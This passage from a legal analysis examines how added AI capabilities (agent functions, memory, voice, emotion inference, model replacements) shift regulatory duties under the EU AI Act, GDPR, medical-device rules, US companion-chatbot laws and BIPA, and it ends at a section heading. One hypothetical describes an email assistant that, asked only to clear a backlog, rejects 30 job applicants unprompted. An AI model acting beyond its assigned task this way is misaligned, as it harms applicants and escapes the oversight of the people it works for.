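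Video analysis alone is harder to judge, since the tool would still be ranking outside applicants for the same jobs. But the vendor's accuracy and bias figures would not measure how the new function treats people with different faces, accents or cameras. Unless the vendor foresaw video analysis, the function very likely affects compliance. If the vendor had added it, the vendor would need the new assessment, and the retailer could leave the function off until it saw the result.

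Schnurr also describes smaller changes whose status is uncertain. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. None of these adds a capability, but applying the tool to every job could matter more than many new functions, because a skills profile written for shop assistants may be useless for choosing a finance director. Adjusting the settings within a range the vendor has tested seems the safest of these changes, because the vendor could have foreseen it.

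### A vendor that replaces the underlying model

In another version of the example, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the hiring tool with a newer one, and the accuracy of the tool's predictions changes significantly. The retailer has changed nothing, so it does not become the provider. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends on which changes it had planned.

The exception for learning systems fits this case poorly, because the system has not adapted itself. The vendor would have to show that it foresaw the replacement. It can set conditions that any successor must meet, even though it cannot describe a model that does not exist yet. Suppose the assessment allows any successor that agrees with expert recruiters on at least 90% of a fixed set of applications, with a gap of no more than two percentage points between men and women. A new model that scores 93% with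 a one-point gap would meet these conditions, but one that scores 95% with a four-point gap would not, even though it agrees with the recruiters more often.

Vendors have a practical reason to write such plans: a model version may last little more than a year. A vendor that had not planned for replacements might need a new conformity assessment almost every year to keep its product running.

Accuracy limits would not catch a new capability, however. If the successor also accepts images, the hiring tool might start using the photographs some applicants attach to their CVs. It could pass every accuracy test while using information that nobody had assessed. A good plan would also specify which inputs, tools and permissions the system is allowed to have after the change.

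### A general assistant that becomes an agent

In Schnurr's next example, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Staff in the personnel department still rank applicants themselves, but some ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company the provider of a high-risk system. A university has a similar problem if lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample answers but mark students' work by hand.

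Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. That concern is fair, but so is the concern that a high threshold would miss risky uses. A recruiter who reads only the assistant's summary may reject someone because of what it left out. The risk seems to depend more on whether people read the original CVs before deciding than on whether the assistant produced a "summary" or a "ranking".

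The uncertainty grows when the supplier adds agent functions. Suppose the company connects the assistant to its email and calendars, and a personnel officer asks it to find the three best applicants for a warehouse job and invite them to interview. This is plainly candidate selection, so if the company permits it, it has adopted a high-risk use. If one employee does this against company policy, the system is harder to classify, because that looks more like misuse than a change in the system's purpose.

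Suppose a manager asks the assistant only to clear a backlog of email. It finds 40 job applications, judges 30 of them unsuitable and sends refusals. Nobody decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr argues that the rule about changing a system's purpose is not well suited to such cases, because the purpose emerges from the system's behaviour rather than from anyone's decision.

The Commission's draft guidelines may bring the email assistant into the high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That classification might not settle whether the supplier or the company is responsible for the 30 refusals.

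The Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues think this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted rules that would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. They classify agents by the field they work in, the outside actions they take and the people whose rights those actions affect. By this approach, an agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk. Such an agent is easy to classify if it was sold for those tasks, but the example is also a useful warning for a company whose general assistant has started to do them.

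They advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. Deployers could usefully do the same. An administrator who discovers that the assistant can read the recruitment mailbox can disconnect the mailbox, which is much easier than arguing later about the assistant's intended purpose.

Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. If they are right, a company that let a general agent gradually take on recruitment work would have to make the agent's behaviour traceable or stop using it for that work, because completing the missing paperwork would not make the agent compliant.

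### A call-centre tool that infers workers' emotions

A call centre licenses a tool that suggests replies to customers' typed messages. The supplier then adds a voice mode that shows supervisors how stressed or angry each worker sounds on calls. The new modality takes the product from an ordinary use to a prohibited one.

The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists this among nine prohibited practices and notes that the ban took effect in February 2025. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Typed text is not normally biometric data, but measurements of a voice's pitch and rhythm can be.

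The call centre cannot rely on the postponement of the high-risk rules or on a conformity assessment by the supplier. The ban covers using such a system as well as supplying it, so the fact that the function was on by default would be a poor excuse once supervisors were looking at the scores. The call centre should switch the function off immediately, or stop using voice mode if the supplier provides no switch.

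Small differences in design can change how the Act classifies a system. Under recital 18, detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion, so a simple volume meter would be allowed. A function that transcribes calls and labels only the words is probably outside the definition too, because it does not analyse the voice.

The ban does not cover customers' emotions, but Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. If the supplier analysed both voices on a call, scoring the worker's emotions would be illegal now, while scoring the customer's would come under the high-risk rules from December 2027.

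A system that gains image generation can fall under a newer ban. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier can break this rule by releasing, without adequate safeguards, a system that foreseeably and reproducibly creates such material. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. A company whose design software gained an inadequately safeguarded image generator would therefore not break the rule by making posters with it.

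### Systems with no baseline, and many small updates

The test for a substantial modification works poorly for general-purpose systems because they have no assessed baseline against which to measure a change. A regulator would have only the supplier's technical and marketing materials for comparison, which may change whenever the product does.

An assistant could gain speech, memory and access to a mailbox within a year without needing a new conformity assessment under the Act, as long as its purpose stayed outside the high-risk class. Other laws may still require the deployer to update its risk assessment. The Commission's draft addresses part of the problem by linking a system's purpose to what it can feasibly do, but does not specify an earlier version of the system to compare against.

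Even where there is a baseline, the effects of small updates can add up. Suppose a vendor assesses a hiring tool at 90% accuracy and sets 87% as the minimum. Each later update lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which looks trivial on its own, but the fourth brings it down to 86.8%, below the minimum. Because Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, the vendor should compare every update with the version it assessed, not with the previous one.

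The combined effect of new functions is harder to assess than a sum of percentages. Access to email and permission to send messages are both ordinary office functions, but together they could let the hiring tool reject applicants without anyone checking.

Schnurr suggests periodic checks as a backstop for this problem. Routine updates would normally remain outside the rules on substantial modification, but the checks would determine whether a series of them had together become substantial. Schnurr acknowledges that this would add compliance work but does not estimate how much or propose how often the checks should take place.

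The checks might cost a vendor little if it already keeps a good log of its changes, since the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release anyway. Less frequent checks would be cheaper, but with a check only every January, a tool that crossed the threshold in February could run for eleven months before anyone noticed. Regular checks still seem necessary if regulators are to be lenient about individual updates, because a vendor could otherwise avoid reassessment by splitting a large change into small ones.

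A periodic check would be less useful for general-purpose systems, because the reviewer would still need an earlier assessment for comparison. Schnurr asks the AI Office for separate guidance on those systems, including cases where staff gradually start using an ordinary system for high-risk work.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Ferrario treats substantial modification as a question of identity. On this reading, the conformity assessment establishes what the system is, monitoring checks that it stays that way, and a substantial modification legally makes it a different system. This explains why the Act requires a new assessment, but it doesn't provide a way to tell when a change is substantial.

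Ferrario takes a test from the philosophy of artefacts. It uses the system's function (F), its trustworthiness profile (P) and its trustworthiness level (L). The profile is the set of commitments that define working properly, such as accuracy, fairness and useful explanations, and the level measures how well the system meets them. A system remains the same from time t₁ to time t₂ if:

F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂)

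Ferrario applies this to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The system's accuracy is stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but doctors find the new explanations useless when they talk to patients' families. By Ferrario's test, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, so the system is no longer the same unless the provider set out those changes in advance.

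This approach is helpful for capability expansions because it does not rely on accuracy alone. A product that gains memory can perform its old task exactly as well as before but still need new commitments about what it stores and for how long. Taken literally, though, the requirement of equal trustworthiness levels would mean that almost any update that changed performance created a new system.

The result also depends on how precisely one describes the function. Adding speech to the repairs assistant changes its function if that function is "answering typed questions about repairs", but not if it is "answering tenants' questions about repairs". Ferrario recognises that functions can be broad or narrow, and recommends that providers state intended purposes more precisely and in a form that others can test. Ferrario offers the framework as an aid to audits, not as a proven compliance procedure.

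Ferrario also argues that the Act has no internal test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same at a single moment. Staged releases make this a practical problem. If a vendor releases a new function to one hospital before another, results from the first hospital may not apply to the second.

Schnurr notes that if a vendor tries out a new version of a high-risk system on some of its users, a regulator could treat the trial either as development or as deployment of a modified system. In the second case, the vendor might need a new assessment before starting the trial. The Act does allow testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, with a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent.

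### The new dates and the rule for older systems

In July 2026, the Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators.

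Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the cut-off date is exempt from the Act, except for its bans, unless the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The Omnibus also moved the cut-off, which was previously 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together. The Commission's May draft still gives the old date, so deployers should not rely on it for this point.

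A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so a new capability can end the exemption. Suppose a vendor has sold a hiring tool in the EU since 2025. If the vendor adds video analysis in November 2027, before the cut-off, the tool remains exempt, but if it waits until January 2028, the tool will probably have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment. Vendors therefore have an incentive to release major functions before December 2027 and to describe later ones as minor.

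Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption depends on when the first unit of the same "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market, not on when a particular customer bought it. A retailer that first buys the hiring tool in 2029 could still receive an exempt system if the design has not changed. This makes sense for machines with model numbers, but an online service that changes every week has no obvious units. Whether such a service stays exempt may depend on when two versions count as the same system, a question Ferrario raises.

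Exempt systems have the same baseline problem as general-purpose ones. A tool sold before the cut-off may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case nobody can check whether its provider foresaw a later change. A deployer that wants to know whether its system is still exempt should record what the system could do on 2 December 2027.

The Act is less clear about a vendor that changes only a system's intended purpose. The recital mentions significant changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) refers only to design. A vendor that began marketing an exempt recruitment tool for promotion decisions, without altering the software, might argue that the tool was still exempt. The recital supports the opposite reading, but a recital cannot override the wording of an article.

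The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This deadline would clearly cover a hiring tool built for local councils, but it might not cover one that its vendor sells mainly to shops and that one council happens to use.

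## Which other laws can a new feature bring into play?

The EU AI Act classifies most systems by purpose, but some other laws apply based at least partly on what a product does or what data it collects. Under those laws, one new feature can turn a note-taking tool into a medical device or a chatbot into a regulated "companion". A voice feature can also start collecting biometric data, such as voiceprints, from people who never agreed to it.

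### An AI scribe that starts to suggest diagnoses

An AI scribe records a medical consultation and turns it into notes. In July 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which uses nine examples to explain when a scribe is a medical device in Great Britain. Guidance from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) gives eight examples, several of them almost identical to the MHRA's.

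| What the scribe does | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises it for the clinician to check | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests codes for conditions named aloud | Not a device | Not a device |
| Drafts a letter using the patient's record | Not a device if it only presents existing information | Not a device if it also leaves the clinician to decide what in the record is relevant |
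| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Device | Device, sometimes exempt from registration |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Device | Device |

The distinction can be fine when a scribe suggests clinical codes, the standard labels health services use to record conditions. The scribe is doing clerical work if it offers the code for type 2 diabetes after the doctor names the condition. But if the patient has mentioned only thirst and weight loss, offering that code in effect suggests a diagnosis. A supplier could cross this line by switching to a model that infers more from the conversation. The MHRA does not treat an unintended output as a new purpose in itself, but it expects manufacturers to design products that stay within their stated purpose.

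A supplier can also turn a scribe into a medical device without changing the software. In one of MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer, however, does not stop a scribe from being a device. Both regulators describe a scribe with an optional "insights" function that suggests diagnoses, and both class it as a device even though its maker says the product is only for summaries.

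In Great Britain, makers of medical devices in Class IIa or above need certification from an outside body, which Class I devices don't require. The MHRA puts software in Class IIa if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, and clinicians are meant to rely on that information when choosing treatment. An update that adds such a feature could therefore take an AI scribe from no device regulation to needing outside certification.

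According to the law firm Burges Salmon, earlier NHS England guidance suggested that using generative AI for summaries could be enough to make a scribe a medical device. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of products on offer in November 2025, found 118 scribes available to UK clinicians, only nine of which explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. Under the MHRA's new guidance, many of the other suppliers may have been right not to claim device status. But when a supplier makes no claim, a hospital cannot tell whether the supplier has considered the question.

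Suppliers' descriptions may also differ from what their products do. In a TGA review reported by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), developers said their scribes only summarised notes, but users said the scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned.

US law treats suggested diagnoses differently. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support. It also excludes some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. An AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis and explains its reasoning might therefore fall outside US device law, if it meets the section's other conditions.

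The MHRA's examples include no such exception. Australia has a narrower one. A scribe that only supports a clinician's decision does not need to be registered if it shows how it reached each recommendation and does not analyse data from another medical device. The supplier must still notify the TGA, and the scribe is still a regulated device.

### Who has to act when a scribe changes

The manufacturer has the main legal duty. MHRA expects it to reconsider whether the medical device rules apply each time the product changes. In Australia, a developer whose update turns a scribe into a medical device must remove the new function, qualify for the exemption, or stop supplying the product until it is registered.

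Deployers are expected to check too. In a July letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and MHRA told NHS boards to have a process for reviewing any new function that might alter a product's regulatory status. Boards should also have contractual rights to manage such changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model. The TGA similarly advises health professionals to check regularly whether updates have changed a scribe's purpose.

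Staff can create some new functions themselves, and these will not appear in release notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that a user's free-text instructions can lead a scribe to produce output beyond its intended purpose. For example, a doctor might save a template that ends "and list anything I may have missed". A hospital that wants to know what its scribe does should therefore check its staff's templates as well as the supplier's announcements.

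Neither regulator gives a specific rule for a function that is present but switched off. The "insights" example suggests that an optional function counts if the manufacturer offers and promotes it, even if a particular clinician never uses it. The TGA's remedy is to remove the function, so turning it off by default may not be enough. A supplier has a better argument that the function doesn't count if it has disabled it for every customer in the country and does not advertise it there. The hospital should get this in writing, because its administrator's decision to leave the function off probably does not change the product's class.

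### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The manufacturer of a US medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for specific future changes when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how, and the August 2025 version keeps the same three parts of the plan.

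The manufacturer begins by describing each planned change. The FDA recommends keeping these changes few, specific and testable. The manufacturer should also explain how often updates will occur, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from two makes of machine, and it wants to add a third. The FDA lists new sources of the same kind of input among the changes that may suit a plan, along with retraining on new data to improve accuracy and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

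The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing updates. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass mark in advance. For example, the X-ray company might commit to testing the software on 500 images of collapsed lungs from the third make of machine, and to releasing the update only if the software detects at least 460 of them (92%) without raising more false alarms than before.

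The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests address the risks. For instance, the new machine might produce images with lower contrast, which could hide a small collapse. The company would then need to include enough small collapses among its 500 test images to test whether this happens.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised both, the manufacturer can make a change the plan describes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. It must still record the change in its quality system. If the plan does not cover the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the manufacturer makes a covered change without following the protocol, it will probably need a new application, and releasing the update without one can lead to seizure of the device or a court order.

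A plan cannot change the device's intended use. It generally also cannot change the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for), although the FDA may accept narrow exceptions, such as use with an additional device. The X-ray company therefore could not use its plan to add lung cancer detection. Minor changes that would not need an application anyway do not belong in the plan either.

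This makes the plan much more useful for improving a device than for expanding what it can do. It also doesn't help the maker of a scribe that is not yet a device, because the FDA authorises a plan only as part of authorising a device. If that scribe gained a diagnostic function that US law regulates, its maker would first need authorisation for the scribe.

The duties under the plan fall on the manufacturer, but a hospital can learn from the plan what may change. The FDA recommends that manufacturers disclose the plan in the labelling and warn there that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that public summaries list the planned changes and describe how users will be told about them. Few deployers of ordinary office software get comparable information.

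### When a chatbot becomes a companion

Several US states regulate companion chatbots, mainly because of concerns about children and about users at risk of suicide. Their definitions of a companion chatbot differ in ways that matter to a business whose chatbot gains memory. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the definitions in California, Oregon and Washington, and the table adds New York's.

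| State and start date | What makes a chatbot a companion | Is memory required? | When a customer-service bot is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 5 November 2025 | It simulates a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Yes | A business uses it solely for customer service |
| California, 1 January 2026 | It gives human-like responses and can meet social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions | Not mentioned | It is "used only" for customer service or certain other business tasks |
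| Oregon, 1 January 2027 | Much the same as New York | Yes | It operates solely for customer service |
| Washington, 1 January 2027 | It gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions | Not mentioned | It does not both sustain a relationship and produce output likely to cause an emotional response |

New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) requires all three features, so a chatbot that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings does not meet the definition. If a chatbot already asks such questions and discusses personal matters, adding memory could make it meet the definition.

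California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not mention memory, but memory makes it much easier for a chatbot to sustain a relationship. Without it, a chatbot can be friendly but cannot ask on Thursday how Tuesday's job interview went. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition of a companion chatbot as slightly broader than New York's because it does not require the chatbot to retain the user's history or start conversations unprompted. Gluck notes that definitions based on capability may cover tutors and general assistants even if companionship is not their main function.

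### How far the customer-service exclusion reaches

Suppose a Californian property company uses a repairs assistant like the housing association's. The supplier adds memory and a friendlier style, and the assistant starts greeting tenants by name and asking whether they are feeling better. California's exclusion should still apply as long as the company uses the assistant only for customer service. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes the excluded bots as "single-interaction chatbots", but the exclusion contains no such limit.

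The word "only" is more of a problem, because a company that invites lonely tenants to chat with the assistant in the evenings no longer uses it only for customer service. The case is less clear if the company promotes the assistant only for repairs but some tenants confide in it anyway. The company could argue that it decides what the assistant is for, while a tenant could argue that "used" includes what users do with it. Before California's governor signed the bill, another law firm, Crowell & Moring, warned that the definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants.

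Washington's exclusion is narrower because it depends on the assistant's behaviour as well as its job. Remembering a tenant's boiler model should not affect the exclusion. But if the assistant sustains a relationship and its replies are likely to cause an emotional response, the company loses the exclusion, even if it still uses the assistant only for repairs. Oregon's exclusion is safer for the company because it covers software that operates solely for customer service, whatever its ability to converse.

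New York's law is less of a concern for employers because it excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. New York and Washington also define a user as someone who uses the chatbot for personal purposes. California has no such definition, but it excludes bots used only for a business's operations.

A deployer that operates in several states will need to check more than these four laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a Nebraska law on conversational AI that takes effect in July 2027, and a Tennessee law that prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. A new persona could violate the Tennessee law even if the system has no memory feature.

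California's governor signed more bills in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. A deployer relying on the 2025 definition should first check whether those bills changed it.

### Who counts as the operator of a companion

The duties fall on the "operator", which can be the vendor, the deployer or both. In California, the operator is whoever makes the companion chatbot platform available to users. That description fits a property company that puts another firm's chatbot on its website. Oregon and Washington also include whoever controls the chatbot or access to it, which could cover a vendor that runs the chatbot on its own servers.

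An operator cannot easily meet these duties after a new feature has triggered them. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law, 2025) prohibits an operator from providing a companion without a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. California requires a similar protocol. A property company is unlikely to have one ready when its supplier switches on memory.

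If a chatbot's memory feature is switched off, the chatbot probably does not meet New York's or Oregon's definition, because it retains nothing about its users. California's phrase "capable of" is more open to argument. The sensible reading is that the law covers the chatbot as users can access it, not what its supplier could enable. That reading is strongest if only the company's administrator can turn memory on. If any user can turn it on from a menu, the chatbot is capable of remembering for all practical purposes.

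A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 supports this distinction. It covers certain social and gaming platforms used by children, and defines an integrated AI companion as one that is an "accessible or usable feature" of the platform, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*. This definition would probably include a companion that a user can switch on, but would exclude one that no user can reach.

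### Voices and faces as biometric data

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 applies when a private organisation obtains a biometric identifier, which the Act defines as a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry. Before obtaining one, the organisation must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must then get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. Government bodies are exempt, so the Act would apply to a private landlord in Chicago but not to the city's public housing authority.

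The list does not include sound recordings, and the Act expressly excludes photographs. But courts have generally allowed claims over face measurements that software takes from photographs. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on what the product does with the recording or image.

Suppose a company's meeting assistant starts to accept speech. If it only transcribes, it doesn't need a voiceprint. If it later gains the ability to recognise Maria's voice and put her name beside her words in every meeting, it has to store measurements of her voice, and those measurements are very likely a voiceprint. The company then needs a release from Maria and from any outside guest whose voice the assistant learns to recognise.

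An assistant that labels people only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" is the difficult case. It usually measures their voices to tell them apart, even if it deletes the measurements when the meeting ends. BIPA sets no minimum storage time, so quick deletion is not a complete defence. The vendor's better argument is that the measurements cannot identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about temporary face measurements that Facebook had made of people without accounts. A vendor that can match its voice measurements to named employees would find this argument much harder to make.

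A medical scribe may avoid the problem for patients, because BIPA excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting. But a daughter who accompanies her father to the appointment is not a patient. NHS England advises hospitals to ask suppliers whether a scribe links each person to their speech, and the same question would be useful in Illinois.

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 restricts processing such data to uniquely identify a person. An organisation that does this needs one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, as well as an ordinary legal basis. Recognising Maria from meeting to meeting would normally fall under Article 9. Separating two unnamed speakers for a single transcript probably would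 not, though the recording would still be personal data.

A deployer has to check a new feature against each law separately. For example, a feature that infers emotions from a voice may fall outside the GDPR's definition of biometric data if it does not identify anyone. The EU AI Act's definition does not require identification, so the same feature can still come under that Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions.

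Under BIPA, both the vendor and the deployer can be responsible. Courts have allowed claims against both the companies that supplied fingerprint time clocks and the employers that used them. Under the GDPR, the controller, usually the deployer, has the main duty. The vendor acts as its processor, but becomes a controller if it uses the voice data for its own purposes, such as improving its products.

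Neither law applies to a biometric function that is truly off, because it collects nothing. The deployer should check that the switch stops the measurements and does not merely hide the results. If an administrator turns off speaker names but the vendor still calculates voiceprints, the legal problem remains.

### Classing by capability and classing by purpose

If a law classes products by purpose, it can treat two identical products differently, as the MHRA does with two scribes that both only summarise. California's law classes chatbots by capability, so it can cover one that is able to sustain a relationship even if nobody sells it for that use. Most of these rules combine the two approaches. California's exclusions depend on how a business uses the chatbot, and the TGA infers a scribe's purpose partly from what it can do.

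The best argument for classifying medical devices by purpose is that general-purpose models can do so many things. Almost any chat assistant will suggest a diagnosis if someone describes their symptoms, so a rule based only on capability would make all of them medical devices, including one an accountant uses to tidy spreadsheets. Suppliers can also plan around a purpose. They can test an AI scribe thoroughly for summarising consultations, but they can't test everything the underlying model might do.

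The drawback is that the supplier writes the product's stated purpose. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI scribe, the risk to the patient is the same even if the brochure called the scribe an administrative tool. Regulators can disregard a disclaimer that contradicts what the product does, but they have to find the contradiction first, and the TGA's review suggests that suppliers' descriptions often differ from users' experience.

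Classifying a system by its capabilities addresses this problem directly, and a deployer can test those capabilities without relying on the supplier's marketing. A hospital could stage a consultation in which nobody names a disease, then check whether the AI scribe's notes name one. This approach also suits features that are on by default, since people face the risk whether or not the supplier intended the use.

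Capabilities are often a matter of degree. An AI scribe that suggests a diagnosis once in a thousand consultations is in some sense capable of diagnosis, and California's law gives no test for when a chatbot can "sustain a relationship". A model update could also change the legal classification of thousands of customers' products at once, without any of those customers deciding to do anything new.

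BIPA avoids some of these difficulties because its main duties depend on what an organisation actually collects, which is easier to establish than a purpose or a potential ability. A function that is switched off collects nothing, so it does not trigger those duties. The disadvantage is that the organisation needs a release before it collects the first voiceprint, so one that discovers the function after collection has begun has already broken the rule.

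For medical scribes, NHS England and MHRA combine the two approaches sensibly. The hospital reviews the product when it gains a new function, and the manufacturer's intended purpose then largely determines the product's class. Other deployers could likewise check a product's class whenever it gains a new capability, without assuming that the class has changed. A property company whose chatbot gains memory might need only an hour to compare the chatbot with the definitions in the states where the company operates, and it should do so before turning the feature on.

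## When must an existing risk assessment be redone, and how?

Most laws that require a risk assessment also require the organisation to revisit it. They refer to a change in the risk or in the recorded facts, and leave the deployer to judge whether a new function counts as one. For most deployers in Europe, the current rule comes from data protection law. The EU AI Act will add another from December 2027. In the United States, the rules depend on the state and on whether the deployer is a business or a government agency.

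### The GDPR's review duty

Under Article 35(11) of the GDPR, a controller must review, "where necessary", whether its processing still matches its data protection impact assessment. It must do so at least when the risk changes. The UK GDPR contains the same rule, and neither law sets a deadline.

On its own, the paragraph requires only a comparison between the document and what the organisation actually does. Article 35(1) is stricter because it requires an assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. If a new function starts such processing, a review a month later is too late. When a supplier gives 28 days' notice that such a function will be on by default, the deployer in effect has 28 days to complete the assessment, unless an administrator switches the function off first.

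The EU's data protection authorities explained the duty in 2017 guidelines, which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed. Under the guidelines, assessment is a continual process, and changes in functionalities, recipients or combinations of data, among other things, can alter the risk. Most capability expansions involve such changes. For example, memory is a new functionality, and a link to a mailbox combines data that the organisation used to keep apart. The UK's regulator advises organisations to repeat an assessment after a substantial change to the nature, scope, context or purposes of the processing.

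Some deployers will have no assessment to review because they decided at the start that the product was not risky enough to need one. A new function can make that decision wrong, and the deployer then needs its first assessment. A short note of the original reasons, such as "text only, stores nothing", makes it obvious when they no longer hold.

If the new assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can extend that by six weeks. The resulting fourteen weeks is more than three times the longest notice that Microsoft, GitHub or OpenAI gave for the default-on functions described earlier, so the deployer has to keep the function off while it waits for a reply.

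### What the EU AI Act will add

The Act's rule on fundamental rights impact assessments, reproduced on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary shop that uses a hiring tool.

The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Under Article 27(2), a deployer that "considers" that any of this information has changed or is out of date must take the necessary steps to update it.

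Different capability expansions affect different parts of the assessment. Adding speech may widen the group of affected people to include some who never typed a message. Letting the system act without approval changes the description of human oversight. Adding memory would be covered under possible harms, because the entry on time describes how long the deployer uses the system, not how long the system keeps data.

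The word "considers" weakens the duty, since a deployer that never checks for changes will not trigger it. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring deployers of all high-risk systems to monitor them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* summarises the other duties, including keeping logs for at least six months and telling providers and authorities about risks and incidents. The deployer must also suspend use of a system if using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

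According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If a provider adds a function without revising its instructions, its customers will therefore be watching for the wrong problems. A hospital that monitors a triage tool's accuracy, as instructed, might never check whether the tool has started to retain information about patients.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's list of fines does not mention Article 27, so the penalty for an outdated rights assessment will generally depend on national law. The July 2026 Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office fine companies for breaches outside that list, but the Office supervises deployers only if they, or a company in the same group, also provide the system.

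The European Parliament and Council also reduced the paperwork. In its rights assessment, a deployer can now refer to or copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire that allows this. However, one outdated paragraph about data storage can then make both assessments wrong.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that member states may demand more from public bodies. If so, a member state could add the deadline that Article 27(2) lacks.

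Article 26 applies from the two postponed dates for high-risk systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 27 covers only the purposes on the Act's list, such as hiring, so it applies from the earlier date, 2 December 2027.

Article 27 applies to the "first use" of a system, which also leaves unclear whether it covers older tools that lose their exemption. If a city council has used an exempt hiring tool since 2025 and the vendor adds video analysis in 2028, the council could argue that its first use was in 2025. The safer reading is that the modified tool counts as a new system, so the council should finish an assessment before using the updated version.

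### California, Colorado and US federal agencies

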